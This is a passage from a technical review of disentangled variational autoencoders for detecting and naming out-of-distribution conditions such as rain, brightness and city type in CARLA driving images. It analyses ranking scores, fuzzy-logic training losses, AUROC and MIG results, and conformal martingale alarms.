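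Very low scores are common when nothing in the training ties a factor to a dimension. *AlignSAE* (2025) reports such scores for sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity down into many separate features. Autoencoders trained without concept labels had a MIG of 0.000 on one task and 0.004 on another. When training assigned each concept to a feature, the scores rose to 0.173 and 0.035. The paper attributes the low scores to unsupervised training, which does not push a feature to encode one particular concept exclusively. The same is true of the training that produced the dimensions in the tuned β-VAE.

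### Ranking the dimensions

Once the model is trained, Ramakrishna and colleagues look for the dimensions that respond to each factor. Write KLᵢ(t) for the KL divergence between dimension i's bell curve and the standard normal at frame t. For each group of scenes, the procedure is:

1. For each scene s, average the change between successive frames: dᵢ(s) = average of |KLᵢ(t+1) − KLᵢ(t)|.
2. Compute the variance of dᵢ(s) across the scenes in the group. This is dimension i's score.
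3. Keep the m dimensions with the highest scores. The researchers chose m = 4 for CARLA by judgment.

A dimension whose average change was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the three rain scenes would have a score of 0.04. The top dimension in each group becomes the reasoner for that factor. The groups' lists together form the detector set, which the car uses to decide whether anything has changed.

If the rain setting is constant within each CARLA training scene, as it appears to be, this rule ranks an ideal rain dimension last. Such a dimension might have a mean of 1 in light rain and 2 in heavy rain, a fixed variance, and no other influence on it. Its KL divergence would never change within a scene, so its average change would be zero in every scene. The variance of these averages would then also be zero, the lowest possible value.

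Suppose passing scenery affects the dimension and moves its mean by 0.1 between frames. The KL divergence contains the term ½μ², so this shift changes the divergence by about 0.1 in light rain and 0.2 in heavy rain. The averages now differ between scenes, so the dimension moves up the ranking. The rule, as printed, therefore finds a rain dimension only through its fluctuations. These might come from the rain itself, whose streaks fall differently in every frame, or from something unrelated. Footage in which the rain gradually got heavier would avoid the problem. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention the lack of such gradual changes as a difficulty with real driving data.

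### What the scores say about rain and brightness

The CARLA scores for the five detector dimensions were as follows.

| Dimension | Score in rain group | Score in brightness group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (rain reasoner) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 (brightness reasoner) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 20 | not in top four | 0.07 |
| 29 | 0.02 | not in top four |

The paper's text differs slightly from its table. The text lists five dimensions for each group, although m is 4, and ranks dimension 20 third for rain, where the table omits it. Both give the same union of five dimensions and the same two reasoners, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the detector. Ramakrishna and colleagues kept the five-member lists in the 2022 journal version.

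Dimension 25 looks like a reasonable brightness dimension, with a score more than twice as high for brightness as for rain. Dimension 2 is much less convincing as a rain dimension. It responds almost as much in the brightness group as in the rain group, and it is the rain reasoner only because the other dimensions respond to rain even less. Dimension 25 has the second-highest score for rain, so the two reasoners share information about rain. This kind of sharing is harmful, so harmless duplication can't explain a low MIG here.

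Comparing 0.09 with 0.07 directly could slightly understate how specialised dimension 2 is, since the brightness scenes may have changed the pictures more. We can cancel out such differences by multiplying the two diagonal scores and dividing by the product of the other two, which gives (0.09 × 0.16)/(0.07 × 0.06), or about 3.4. This ratio would be 1 if neither dimension specialised and infinite if the separation were perfect, so the pair does specialise to some extent.

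Each score is a variance computed from only three numbers, one per scene. If those numbers are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. The difference between 0.09 and 0.07 is much smaller than this uncertainty, so another three rain scenes could have produced a different reasoner.

Attribution can still work despite these figures, because they describe how the dimensions behave inside the training range, while an alarm depends on how far a dimension moves outside it. If heavy rain pushes dimension 2 past its threshold and strong light moves it too little to cross, the system can name the right cause even though the dimension responds to both. This happened in the CARLA tests, where raising the brightness to 60% disturbed the rain reasoner slightly but did not set it off. As with the code rotated by 15 degrees,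 though, a larger brightness shift could still set off the rain reasoner, and the scores don't show how large it would have to be.

### Are a few informative dimensions enough?

Ramakrishna and colleagues consider partial disentanglement enough, meaning that a few informative dimensions form a group separate from the uninformative ones. They don't claim full disentanglement, which they consider extremely hard to achieve on real data. When partial disentanglement works, they expect the lists for different factors to contain mostly the same dimensions.

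Dimensions that respond to both rain and brightness are useful for a detector, which has to respond to any change while using as few dimensions as possible. But they make attribution harder. If the lists for rain and brightness contain the same dimensions, only differences in their order and strength can separate the two conditions, and these may be small. When Rahiminasab and colleagues later applied the procedure to rain and type of city, it selected the same dimension for both.

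If two features are correlated and one dimension responds to both, the paper's rule is to attribute any shift in that dimension to both features. For CARLA, the researchers considered one dimension per factor sufficient because the images were synthetic and the features were not highly correlated. But a dimension can mix two factors even when they are completely uncorrelated in the data, as the rotated code shows. Given dimension 2's scores, its shifts might well need to be attributed to both factors.

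The evidence for using only a few dimensions comes from a comparison of detector designs. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran some searches for the highest MIG and others for the best value of the ELBO, the VAE's ordinary training objective. They then tested detectors that read either five selected dimensions or every dimension. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of shifted images that raise an alarm. Minimum sensitivity is the lower of the detector's recall for rain and its recall for brightness.

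| Dimensions, β | Chosen by | F1, five selected | F1, all | Minimum sensitivity, five selected | Minimum sensitivity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 1.4 | MIG (Bayesian, grid) | 96.98% | not reported | 96% | not reported |
| 40, 1.5 | MIG (random) | 80.75% | not reported | 35% | not reported |
| 30, 1.0 | ELBO (Bayesian) | 95.83% | 85.89% | 63% | 73% |
| 40, 1.0 | ELBO (grid) | 84.65% | 68.96% | 54% | 42% |
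| 30, 1.2 | ELBO (random) | 94.90% | 89.73% | 71% | 53% |

Using five dimensions instead of all of them raised F1 by about 5, 10 and 16 points in the three cases that can be compared from the table. This makes sense because the score averages the KL divergence over the dimensions used, and uninformative dimensions dilute the average. Minimum sensitivity rose by 12 and 18 points in two cases but fell by 10 in the third, a model with β = 1.0 and 30 dimensions. In that model, the five selected dimensions evidently lacked some information about rain or brightness that the full set contained.

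Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the best detector's minimum sensitivity of 96% to the informative dimensions. The results in the table aren't enough to show this, because there is none for all 30 dimensions at β = 1.4. Moving from the full code at β = 1.0 to five dimensions at β = 1.4 raises F1 from 85.89% to 96.98% and minimum sensitivity from 73% to 96%, but both β and the selection change. With five dimensions in both cases, raising β from 1.0 to 1.4 adds only about one point of F1 but 33 points of minimum sensitivity. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore seems to come from the choice of model.

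The model with a MIG of 0.0018 reached a minimum sensitivity of 96%, and the one with 0.00032 reached 35%. Although both MIGs are tiny, this difference is the best argument for searching by MIG. But it comes from only two models, which also differ in code size. The 2020 version had a MIG 25 times lower than the later model's, and its detector still reached an F1 of 91.10%, though on different images.

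Selecting dimensions also makes detection faster. The simulated car receives an image every 77 milliseconds. The best detector used five dimensions and took 74 milliseconds per image, whereas the detectors that used every dimension took between 379 and 489 milliseconds, too long to keep up. Selection saved much less time in the 2020 version, where all 30 dimensions took 88 milliseconds and nine selected ones took 74.

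Both the 2021 paper and its journal version swap the formulas for precision and recall. This doesn't affect F1, which treats the two symmetrically, but it could affect minimum sensitivity. If the researchers computed it as printed, the 96% is the share of alarms that were correct, not a measure of how many shifted images the detector caught. Either way, both metrics evaluate only the detector, not the reasoners, so a system that caught every shift without false alarms but attributed all of them to rain would score 100% on both.

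## Assigning a dimension to each factor during training

Users of the tuned β-VAE have to look for a rain dimension after training, and there may not be a good one. The rule-trained VAE, which Rahiminasab and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead assigns a dimension to each factor before training. Training then pushes that dimension to respond to its factor and the other dimensions not to respond to it.

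Rahiminasab's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Disentangling latent space of variational autoencoder with distribution dependent guarantees*, describes assigning a dimension to each factor during training as the third of three attempts. The first trained a separate β-VAE for every factor, which takes a lot of computation to run in a car. The second, the tuned β-VAE, needs only one network, but the dimension that represents a factor can differ between training and use. This can happen even though the network's weights stay the same, because the dimension that responds most to a factor such as rain depends on the images.

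### Four groups and two reserved dimensions

The experiment covers two factors, rain and city, each with two values in the training images. City 3 in CARLA has rural roads and city 4 has highways, so the city factor represents the type of surroundings.

| | Low rain | Moderate rain |
|---|---|---|
| City 3 (rural roads) | group 1 | group 2 |
| City 4 (highways) | group 3 | group 4 |

Rahiminasab and colleagues reserve dimension 3 of a 30-dimensional code for rain and dimension 6 for city, an arbitrary choice.

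The training uses match pairing by group rather than by frame, so two paired images may show different stretches of road in the same city. The two groups in a row of the table differ only in rain, but a pair of images drawn from them may also differ in scenery.

### Rules that can be partly true

Rahiminasab and colleagues write the training goals as logical rules, such as "for every pair of images that differ in rain, dimension 3 differs". In ordinary logic, one exception makes this rule false. A strict true-or-false result would be useless here, because they expect only partial disentanglement and because a false result gives the training no direction to improve in.

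They therefore use a logic with degrees of truth. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which every statement about the data has a truth value between 0 and 1, and a network learns by making a set of statements as true as possible. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017) illustrates the idea with the rule that every cat has a tail. In this logic, the rule means that cats normally have tails, so a tailless cat doesn't refute it.

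The rule-trained VAE combines truth values a and b as follows:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: a × b
- a or b: a + b − ab
- a holds for all cases: 1 − √(average of (1 − a)²)

The first three are standard choices, and *logLTN* (2023) also gives them as its examples of fuzzy operators. The last one replaces "every". If nine cats have tails (truth 1) and one doesn't (truth 0), the rule that every cat has a tail has a truth value of 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68. Each operation is smooth almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can use it directly.

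### The adaptation and isolation rules

Both rules compare the codes of two images x and y from groups that differ in one factor. For each dimension, the encoder gives x a mean μ and a variance σ², and gives y a mean μ′ and a variance σ′². The KL divergence between the two bell curves is

K(x, y) = ½[ln(σ′²/σ²) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/σ′² − 1].

When both variances are 1, K is half the squared difference between the means. K can exceed 1, so Rahiminasab and colleagues normalise it within each training batch to get a truth value. Let a be the normalised K in the factor's reserved dimension, and b the normalised K in all other dimensions.

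The adaptation rule rewards a change in the reserved dimension. Its loss is the negation of "the reserved dimension differs for every pair":

adaptation loss = √(average of (1 − a)²).

It is 0 when the reserved dimension clearly differs in every pair and 1 when it never does.

The isolation rule penalises a change anywhere else. Its loss is the truth value of "the other dimensions differ for every pair":

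isolation loss = 1 − √(average of (1 − b)²).

It is 0 when the other dimensions never differ and 1 when they always do.

These rules make training favour an aligned code over a rotated one, which unlabelled images cannot do. Suppose two images differ by 3 in rain and all variances are 1. In the aligned code, K is 4.5 in the rain dimension and 0 in the city dimension. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, K is 2.25 in both. The rotated code does worse on both rules because the dimension reserved for rain changes less and the city dimension changes more.

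The rules for rain and city also support each other. The isolation rule for city counts dimension 3 among the "other" dimensions, so its value should be the same on a rural road as on a highway. This stops scenery from setting off the rain alarm, at least for the two cities in the training set. No rule does the same for brightness, traffic or time of day, because the groups don't specify them.

### The complete loss

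The other two parts of the loss are the reconstruction error and the KL term of an ordinary VAE. Rahiminasab and colleagues compute both within each group and then combine the groups with a root mean square, √(average of a²), so that a badly reconstructed group counts for more. The total is a plain average of six terms:

loss = (reconstruction + KL + adaptation for rain + adaptation for city + isolation for rain + isolation for city)/6.

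There is no β to tune, but the adaptation terms do work against the KL term because they push the bell curves for low and moderate rain apart. According to Rahiminasab and colleagues, dimension 3 ends up with a mixture of bell curves, one for each familiar level of rain, whereas an ordinary VAE would try to fit all the images under a single curve.

The isolation terms also conflict with the reconstruction term. Paired images can differ in scenery, so a dimension that encodes scenery raises the isolation loss even though it has nothing to do with rain. Training might therefore make the other 28 dimensions encode very little. This would blur the reconstructed images and leave the code with less information about any factor that isn't on the list, but it wouldn't harm the readings for rain and city.

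### Failures that the printed rules tolerate

If the code follows the printed formulas, the losses penalize some kinds of failure only lightly. If one of ten image pairs breaks the rule completely, the adaptation loss is √0.1, or 0.32, and the isolation loss is 1 − √0.9, or 0.05. The isolation loss also corrects most strongly the pairs that already satisfy the rule best and doesn't correct a pair with b = 1 at all, which is the opposite of what you'd want.

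The reason is how the rule is negated. A designer wants the other dimensions to stay the same for every pair, but the loss measures whether they differ for every pair. In ordinary logic, that statement is false if they stay the same for even one pair.

The way the losses are combined has a similar problem. Each factor has two pairs of groups. For rain, one pair compares low with moderate rain on rural roads, and the other does the same on highways. The printed rule joins their losses with "and", which multiplies them. If dimension 3 followed rain perfectly on rural roads (loss 0) but ignored it on highways (loss 1), the product would be 0, and the training would treat the rule as fully satisfied. Joining the losses with "or" would give 1.

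A third weakness of isolation is that it treats all the other dimensions alike. Rain leaking into dimension 6 is the worst case for attribution, because it could cause a false report of an unfamiliar city. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) uses a related constraint when shrinking the trained model, and averages it over all the non-reserved dimensions. If the 2022 rule does the same, dimension 6 has a weight of only 1/29 in the average.

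The training could have failed in these ways while the loss stayed low, so evidence of whether it did has to come from the trained model's readings.

### Deciding whether a reading is familiar

After training, the system needs to know which readings of dimensions 3 and 6 are normal. Rahiminasab and colleagues use 600 calibration images for this, 150 from each of the four groups and none of them from the training set. The procedure is the same for both dimensions:

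1. Encode the calibration images and collect their readings in the reserved dimension.
2. Split the readings into two clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each reading to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its readings. There are two clusters because the calibration images contain two values of each factor.
3. Use the centres to build a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell curves with one over each cluster.
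4. For a new image, compute how probable its reading is under the mixture. If the probability is below a threshold, the image is OOD for that factor.

Suppose the clusters for low and moderate rain are centred on −2 and 2, each has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each contains half of the images. The mixture's density is about 0.4 at a reading of 2, but 0.0001 at 4 and 0.0003 at 0. With a density threshold of 0.01, readings of 0 and 4 would both count as unfamiliar.

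The KL score of the tuned β-VAE measures the distance from a standard normal, so it would treat these readings very differently. With a variance of 0.25, a familiar reading of 2 scores 2.32 and an unfamiliar reading of 0 scores only 0.32. Once the adaptation rule has pushed the familiar values apart, a detector needs to allow for two separate clusters.

The gap between the clusters can cause false alarms. The training images had rain intensities of 0.002–0.003 (low) and 0.005–0.006 (moderate). An intensity of 0.004 might well produce a reading between the two clusters and set off the alarm, although a driving model trained on lighter and heavier rain would probably handle it. The test images included no rain intensities between 0.003 and 0.005.

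### Results in CARLA

The training set had 3,000 images, 750 from each group. For the tests, Rahiminasab and colleagues added two new rain levels, no rain and heavy rain (0.008–0.009), and one new city, CARLA's city 5, which has urban roads. The four rain levels and three cities made twelve groups, eight of them absent from training. The researchers used 2,592 images to test the rain dimension and 1,296 to test the city dimension.

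Rahiminasab and colleagues compared their method with three others: the tuned β-VAE of Ramakrishna and colleagues, the pairwise-similarity method from Chen and Batmanghelich's *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (2019), and the averaging method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues. The last two, both pairwise methods, did not include a way to identify OOD causes, so Rahiminasab's group applied its own clustering and mixture steps to them.

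| Method | AUROC, rain | AUROC, city |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-trained VAE | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Tuned β-VAE | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise similarity | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Averaging of shared dimensions | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The result for city is more impressive than it may look because half of the familiar-city images in that test, 324 out of 648, had either no rain or heavy rain, both outside the range of the training data. A city dimension that couldn't tell unfamiliar rain from an unfamiliar city could score at most 0.75. Dimension 6 scored 0.89, so it must have ignored much of the unfamiliar rain. The test therefore measures attribution as well as detection.

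The rain result is harder to interpret because the paper's numbers are not quite consistent. The paper says that each test set has equal numbers of familiar and OOD images. For rain, this is true only if every image from city 5 counts as OOD, including 324 with low or moderate rain. A rain dimension that ignored the city would score those 324 images as familiar, and its AUROC could not exceed 0.875. If the researchers labelled the images this way, a score of 0.98 would mean that dimension 3 reacts to the new city, which the method is supposed to prevent.

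More likely, they labelled the images by rain, as they do when plotting the readings. The set would then have 1,620 familiar and 972 OOD images. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio between the two, so 0.98 would be a real success.

The method also worked with a different network. In their 2025 follow-up, Rahiminasab and colleagues used the same groups of images but an encoder with five convolutional layers instead of four. It reached 0.97 for rain and 0.88 for city. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a lucky training run, but it can't show that the method works elsewhere, because the team and data were the same.

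### How much the reserved dimensions reveal

Rahiminasab and colleagues also measured the mutual information between each factor and each dimension on the training images. They don't report a MIG, but it can be calculated from their figures. Each factor has two equally common values, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the figures are in nats. They probably are, because the highest of them is also 0.69. For rain in the rule-trained VAE, the gap is (0.36 − 0.01)/0.69, or about 0.51.

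| Method | Factor | Best dimension (information) | Second best (information) | Gap ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-trained VAE | rain | 3 (0.36) | 21 (0.01) | 0.51 |
| Rule-trained VAE | city | 6 (0.69) | 3 (0.02) | 0.97 |
| Tuned β-VAE | rain | 125 (0.28) | 49 (0.28) | 0.00 |
| Tuned β-VAE | city | 49 (0.16) | 125 (0.15) | 0.01 |
| Pairwise similarity | rain | 0 (0.02) | 116 (0.01) | 0.01 |
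| Pairwise similarity | city | 0 (0.69) | 15 (0.38) | 0.45 |
| Averaging of shared dimensions | rain | 28 (0.01) | 30 (0.01) | 0.00 |
| Averaging of shared dimensions | city | 94 (0.01) | 93 (0.01) | 0.00 |

The rule-trained VAE's MIG is 0.74, the average of 0.51 and 0.97. The tuned β-VAE's MIG is about 0.01. If the figures were in bits, the entropy would be 1 and the rule-trained VAE's MIG would be about 0.51, still much higher than the β-VAE's.

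This table shows whether one dimension holds two factors, which MIG alone can't show. Dimension 3 carries only 0.02 of information about the city. Dimension 6 carries at most 0.01 about rain, since it ranks below the second-best dimension for rain. By contrast, the tuned β-VAE's dimension 125 carries 0.28 about rain and 0.15 about the city, and its reading can't be used to separate the two.

These figures also rule out the worst case the multiplied losses would allow, in which the rain dimension works in only one city. The information such a dimension carries about rain could be at most about 0.13, unless it also revealed which city the image came from. Dimension 3 carries 0.36 for rain and almost no information about the city, so it must follow rain to some extent in both cities.

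Even so, 0.36 is only about half of the entropy. A test that confused low with moderate rain in about one image in ten would provide the same amount of information. Dimension 3 is noticeably worse at telling its two familiar values apart than dimension 6, which separates the two cities perfectly, yet it has the higher AUROC for unfamiliar values. Rain has a natural order in which dry weather and heavy rain lie beyond the two ends of the training range, while an urban street isn't at either end of a scale from rural roads to highways.

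### Separating two known cities without detecting a third

A dimension can separate the familiar values of a factor perfectly and still fail to detect a new one. In the pairwise-similarity method, the city dimension carries 0.69 nats of information about the city, the most possible, so it distinguishes rural from highway training images without error. Yet its AUROC for the unseen city is about 0.5, no better than guessing.

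Chen and Batmanghelich also reserve part of the code before training. Someone judges how similar two images are with respect to one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model learns to predict this judgment from the distance between the two readings:

probability of "similar" = sigmoid(η₁(η₂ − squared distance)).

η₂ sets the distance at which two images stop counting as similar, and η₁ sets how sharp that change is. An extra KL penalty on the reserved part keeps other factors out of it. On five image datasets, from handwritten digits to rendered cars, this method's MIG was more than 40% higher than that of the next best method, but each model had to disentangle only one factor.

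With two training cities, the model can predict similarity perfectly by placing all rural images at one point and all highway images at another, far enough apart. This training doesn't determine where an urban street should go. The network may have learned to respond to road width or the amount of greenery, and a street in city 5 could match either familiar city on such a feature. The model would then place the street inside one of the two clusters, and the system would treat the city as familiar.

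Rahiminasab and colleagues offer a different explanation. They say the rival methods' city dimensions are not sensitive enough and that a single bell curve can't represent several cities. Insensitivity may explain the averaging method's result, since that method hardly responded to either factor. It doesn't explain the result of the pairwise-similarity method, whose city dimension distinguished the known cities as well as dimension 6 did. The researchers chose β = 10 for this model, and this penalty may have contributed, since it squeezes the readings towards zero and leaves less room outside the clusters.

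The rule-trained VAE has the same gap. Its adaptation rule only requires rural and highway images to have different readings, so the training does not guarantee the AUROC of 0.89 for urban roads, which was found for one city. Images of a mountain road or an industrial estate might fall inside a familiar cluster.

### How fair the comparison was

The tuned β-VAE may have been at a disadvantage because Rahiminasab and colleagues searched for its β only between 2 and 10, settling on 3.13 with 152 dimensions. This range excluded 1.4, the best β on the earlier CARLA images. That value might not have been the best again, since the data and the latent code size differ here, but it was worth testing.

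The tuned β-VAE would probably have done little better on city had it used the most informative dimension. It read dimension 125, which differs by only 0.01 in the table from the most informative one, dimension 49. The problem is that both mix rain with city. The model's AUROC of 0.25 for city is well below chance, meaning that it usually scored the unseen city as more familiar than the known ones. With heavy rain and dry weather in half of the known-city images, a dimension that responds to rain could easily produce this result.

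The averaging method had no informative dimension, so no selection method could have made it work. Its designers had found β = 1 best in most of their tests, whereas this comparison used β = 6 for rain and β = 4 for city. Both pairwise methods had a separate model for each factor, an advantage over the rule-trained VAE. Rahiminasab and colleagues allowed this because both methods did significantly worse when one model had to handle several factors.

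The experiment is small in other respects, with two factors, two familiar values for each, one simulator and one unseen city. The training, calibration and test sets share no images, but they come from the same groups. If they contain neighbouring frames from the same drives, the familiar test images would look almost like training images, which would make the unfamiliar ones easier to pick out.

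The simulator also made rain and city independent, with the same number of training images for every combination. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* points out that VAEs tend to succeed on synthetic data with well-separated factors and to fail where factors depend on each other. This observation concerns unsupervised training, and grouped images should help. But *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) notes that group-based methods also have difficulty when factors are continuous and when several true factors are unknown. Rain is continuous, and the rule-trained VAE sorts it into bins. Training does not use the order of the bins, because the adaptation rule depends only on how much two readings differ, not on which is higher.

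### Putting intensities in order

If training doesn't enforce an order, the rain dimension could have a value of −2 for low rain, 2 for moderate rain and 0 for a downpour. These values would satisfy the adaptation rule, which never involves the downpour. It would be safer to train the dimension so that its value rises with rain intensity.

In *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision*, Das, Yuhas and colleagues (2024) do this for darkness, lightness and rain. They too choose a latent dimension in advance, and they train it to classify the intensities of one of these features in increasing order. To do this, they add a classification loss and a positional loss to the VAE's loss.

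An ordered dimension can help with attribution. If it keeps rising beyond the training range, rain heavier than any in training will produce a higher reading than any seen in training, and the direction of the shift will distinguish a downpour from dry weather. But training enforces the order only for the intensities in its data, so the reading could level off or fall beyond them.

The method requires more information than match pairing because some of the images need intensity labels. Das and colleagues report that labels for 25% of the training data were enough to train one chosen dimension to classify the intensities of one feature. For a set the size of the 2022 one, that would be 750 labelled images. This result does not show whether several such dimensions would stay separate within a single code, which the isolation rule was designed to ensure.

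Das and colleagues evaluated the method on images from CARLA and from Duckietown, an inexpensive platform for teaching and research on autonomous vehicles. They generated the rain in two ways. When they trained and tested on CARLA, their method beat existing ones by at least 15 (presumably percentage points) in both F1 and precision. Using a second platform goes beyond the 2022 experiment, but the 15-point margin applies only to CARLA.

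Ordering also wouldn't solve the problem of the third city. Rain, darkness and lightness each run from less to more, so an intensity the model has never seen has a natural place on the scale. Rural roads, highways and city streets have no such order, so a dimension for road type can reveal an unfamiliar type only if that type happens to fall outside the known clusters.

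## From a latent reading to an alarm that names a cause

The car receives 13 camera frames a second, and any one can look odd by chance. The tuned β-VAE therefore scores each frame, compares the score with those of 2,000 familiar images, and raises an alarm only if the frames stay unusual for about a second. It runs this procedure in parallel for the detector, which uses five latent dimensions, and for the rain and brightness reasoners, which use one each.

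Ramakrishna and colleagues took most of the procedure from *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020). Cai and Koutsoukos designed it for a simulated emergency braking system and for detecting painted lines that mislead a self-driving car.

### From a frame to a p-value

The encoder turns the frame into 30 bell curves. The score α is the average KL divergence of the selected curves from the standard normal:

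α = (KL₁ + … + KL_L)/L

with L = 5 for the detector and L = 1 for each reasoner. Suppose a rainy frame has divergences of 0.3, 1.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 in dimensions 0, 2, 20, 25 and 29. The detector's score is 0.6, the rain reasoner (dimension 2) scores 1.9 and the brightness reasoner (dimension 25) scores 0.4.

The system compares each score with those of the 2,000 calibration images, which it has stored in advance:

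p = (number of calibration images that score at least α)/2,000.

If 20 of the calibration images have a detector score of 0.6 or more, the detector's p is 0.01. This is a conformal p-value, which requires no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. If the new frame and the calibration images come from the same source, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

One familiar frame in a hundred therefore has a p-value of 0.01 or less. At 13 frames a second, that happens about every eight seconds, far too often to raise an alarm each time. In their braking tests, Cai and Koutsoukos saw the p-values drop when the car passed a speed-limit sign that their network reconstructed badly, then recover once the sign was behind the car.

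The formula has a small flaw. If a frame scores higher than every calibration image, p is zero, and the next step divides by a power of p. The usual definition avoids this by including the new frame among the images it is compared with. The driving software must handle this case somehow, but the paper doesn't explain how.

### Combining twenty p-values

To tell a run of small p-values from a single odd frame, the system combines the last 20 into one number, called a martingale:

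M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1)) × … × (εp₂₀^(ε−1)) dε.

You can think of each factor as the outcome of a bet that the p-value will be small. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. A smaller ε gives larger gains on tiny p-values and larger losses on ordinary ones. Nobody knows in advance which ε will work best, so the integral averages over all of them.

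With two frames it is possible to work out the integral by hand. Let q be the product of the two p-values and a = −ln q. Then

M = ∫₀¹ ε²q^(ε−1) dε = [2 − q(a² + 2a + 2)]/(qa³).

If both p-values are 0.01, then q = 0.0001 and a = 9.21, which gives

M = (2 − 0.011)/(0.0001 × 781) ≈ 25.

If both are 0.5, then q = 0.25 and a = 1.39, which gives

M = (2 − 1.67)/(0.25 × 2.66) ≈ 0.5.

Two unusual frames multiply the stake by 25, while two ordinary ones halve it. The gap grows so large over 20 frames that the system uses the natural logarithm of M. Twenty p-values of 0.01 give a logarithm of about 39, and twenty of 0.5 give about −2.

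If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the martingale M averages exactly 1, so the probability that it reaches a value c is at most 1/c. A value of a million would then be very strong evidence that conditions have changed.

### Why video strains the calculation

The p-values are independent and evenly spread only if the frames are exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that shuffling the whole sequence would not change its probability. Unlike shuffled photographs of unrelated roads, video doesn't meet this condition, because each frame closely resembles the one before it. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that on a long video, the martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions.

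They address this by using a short window. They argue that if frames arrive much faster than the scene changes, consecutive frames differ mainly by random noise, so you can briefly treat them as exchangeable. They concede that the p-values in the window are still not guaranteed to be independent or uniformly distributed.

In the CARLA experiment, the frames overlap so much that the assumption of independence looks doubtful. At 0.5 metres per second, 20 frames cover about three quarters of a metre of road. Suppose the car enters a deep shadow and every frame in the window has a p-value of 0.05. The logarithm of the martingale M is then 16.3, so M is about 12 million. If the frames were independent, the chance of M getting this large would be at most one in 12 million. But if the 20 frames are nearly identical, the chance is closer to one in 20, which is the chance that a single familiar frame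 has a p-value this low.

### The cumulative sum and the threshold

Ramakrishna and colleagues add a second safeguard, a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which builds up only while the martingale stays high:

S(next) = max(0, S + ln M − ω).

The weight ω is subtracted from the sum S at every frame, and an alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ. The detector uses ω = 14 and τ = 100, and the reasoners use ω = 18 and τ = 130. For ln M to stay at 14, all 20 p-values would have to be about 0.06, and for it to stay at 18, about 0.044. Higher p-values let S fall back towards zero.

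The cumulative sum filters out brief disturbances but not long ones. The shadowed stretch of road, with its steady 16.3, would add 2.3 to the sum at each frame and set off the alarm after another 44 frames, which is 3.4 seconds or 1.7 metres of road.

Cai and Koutsoukos considered the window sufficient on its own and compared the windowed martingale directly with a threshold. They used a cumulative sum only in a version without a window, which draws several samples from the VAE for each frame and computes a p-value for each. Ramakrishna and colleagues used both a window and a cumulative sum, which makes the detector steadier but slower.

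Neither form of the driving detector has a proven false-alarm rate. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, analyse a version that does. It uses a martingale over the entire sequence rather than a window, and raises an alarm when the martingale is at least c times its lowest value since the last alarm. If the observations are independent and come from one distribution, the average time between false alarms is at least c observations. For a camera taking 13 frames a second, c = 46,800 would keep false alarms to about one an hour on average. This result doesn't apply to the driving version, because that version adds up logarithms from overlapping windows. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose its ω and τ by trial and error, balancing false alarms against delay.

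An unwindowed martingale loses most of its bets during a long familiar stretch and shrinks, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that it may take a long time to recover when conditions change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the familiar stretch. Their method starts a new martingale at every time step and combines them, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one simulation, it detected the change up to about 350 times faster. A 20-frame window avoids the same problem more crudely, by discarding everything older than a second and a half. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also assume independent observations, so as of September 2026 their theory doesn't cover video either.

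### Reading the three alarms together

When the detector's sum passes its threshold, the car switches to the simulator's autopilot, and the reasoners supply the explanation.

| Detector | Rain reasoner | Brightness reasoner | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | familiar conditions |
| high | high | low | rain |
| high | low | high | brightness |
| high | high | high | rain and brightness |
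| high | low | low | some other cause |

The last row lets the system report a change it can't name, which a simple choice between rain and brightness would not allow. Hodge and colleagues write that a deployed system needs a plan for each alert, covering the immediate action, an assessment of the impact and the steps to fix the problem. When the system can't name the cause, the immediate action would have to be safe for almost any cause.

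The system can also report "some other cause" by mistake. The reasoners' settings are stricter than the detector's, so a moderate increase in rain may set off the detector but not the rain reasoner. For example, if the rain held both sets of p-values at 0.05, ln M would be 16.3 for each. That is above the detector's weight of 14 but below the reasoner's weight of 18, so the system would eventually report an unknown cause even though the cause is rain.

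The paper's rule doesn't cover the opposite case, in which a reasoner is above its threshold and the detector is below its own. This could happen because each reasoner supplies only one of the five dimensions that the detector averages, so a rise in that dimension raises the average by only a fifth as much. As described, the car would keep its current controller, since only the detector triggers a change.

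### Unseen values that land near zero

The p-value counts only the calibration images that score at least as high as the new frame, so an unusually low score is never treated as suspicious. This matters because the score measures distance from the standard normal rather than from the familiar readings.

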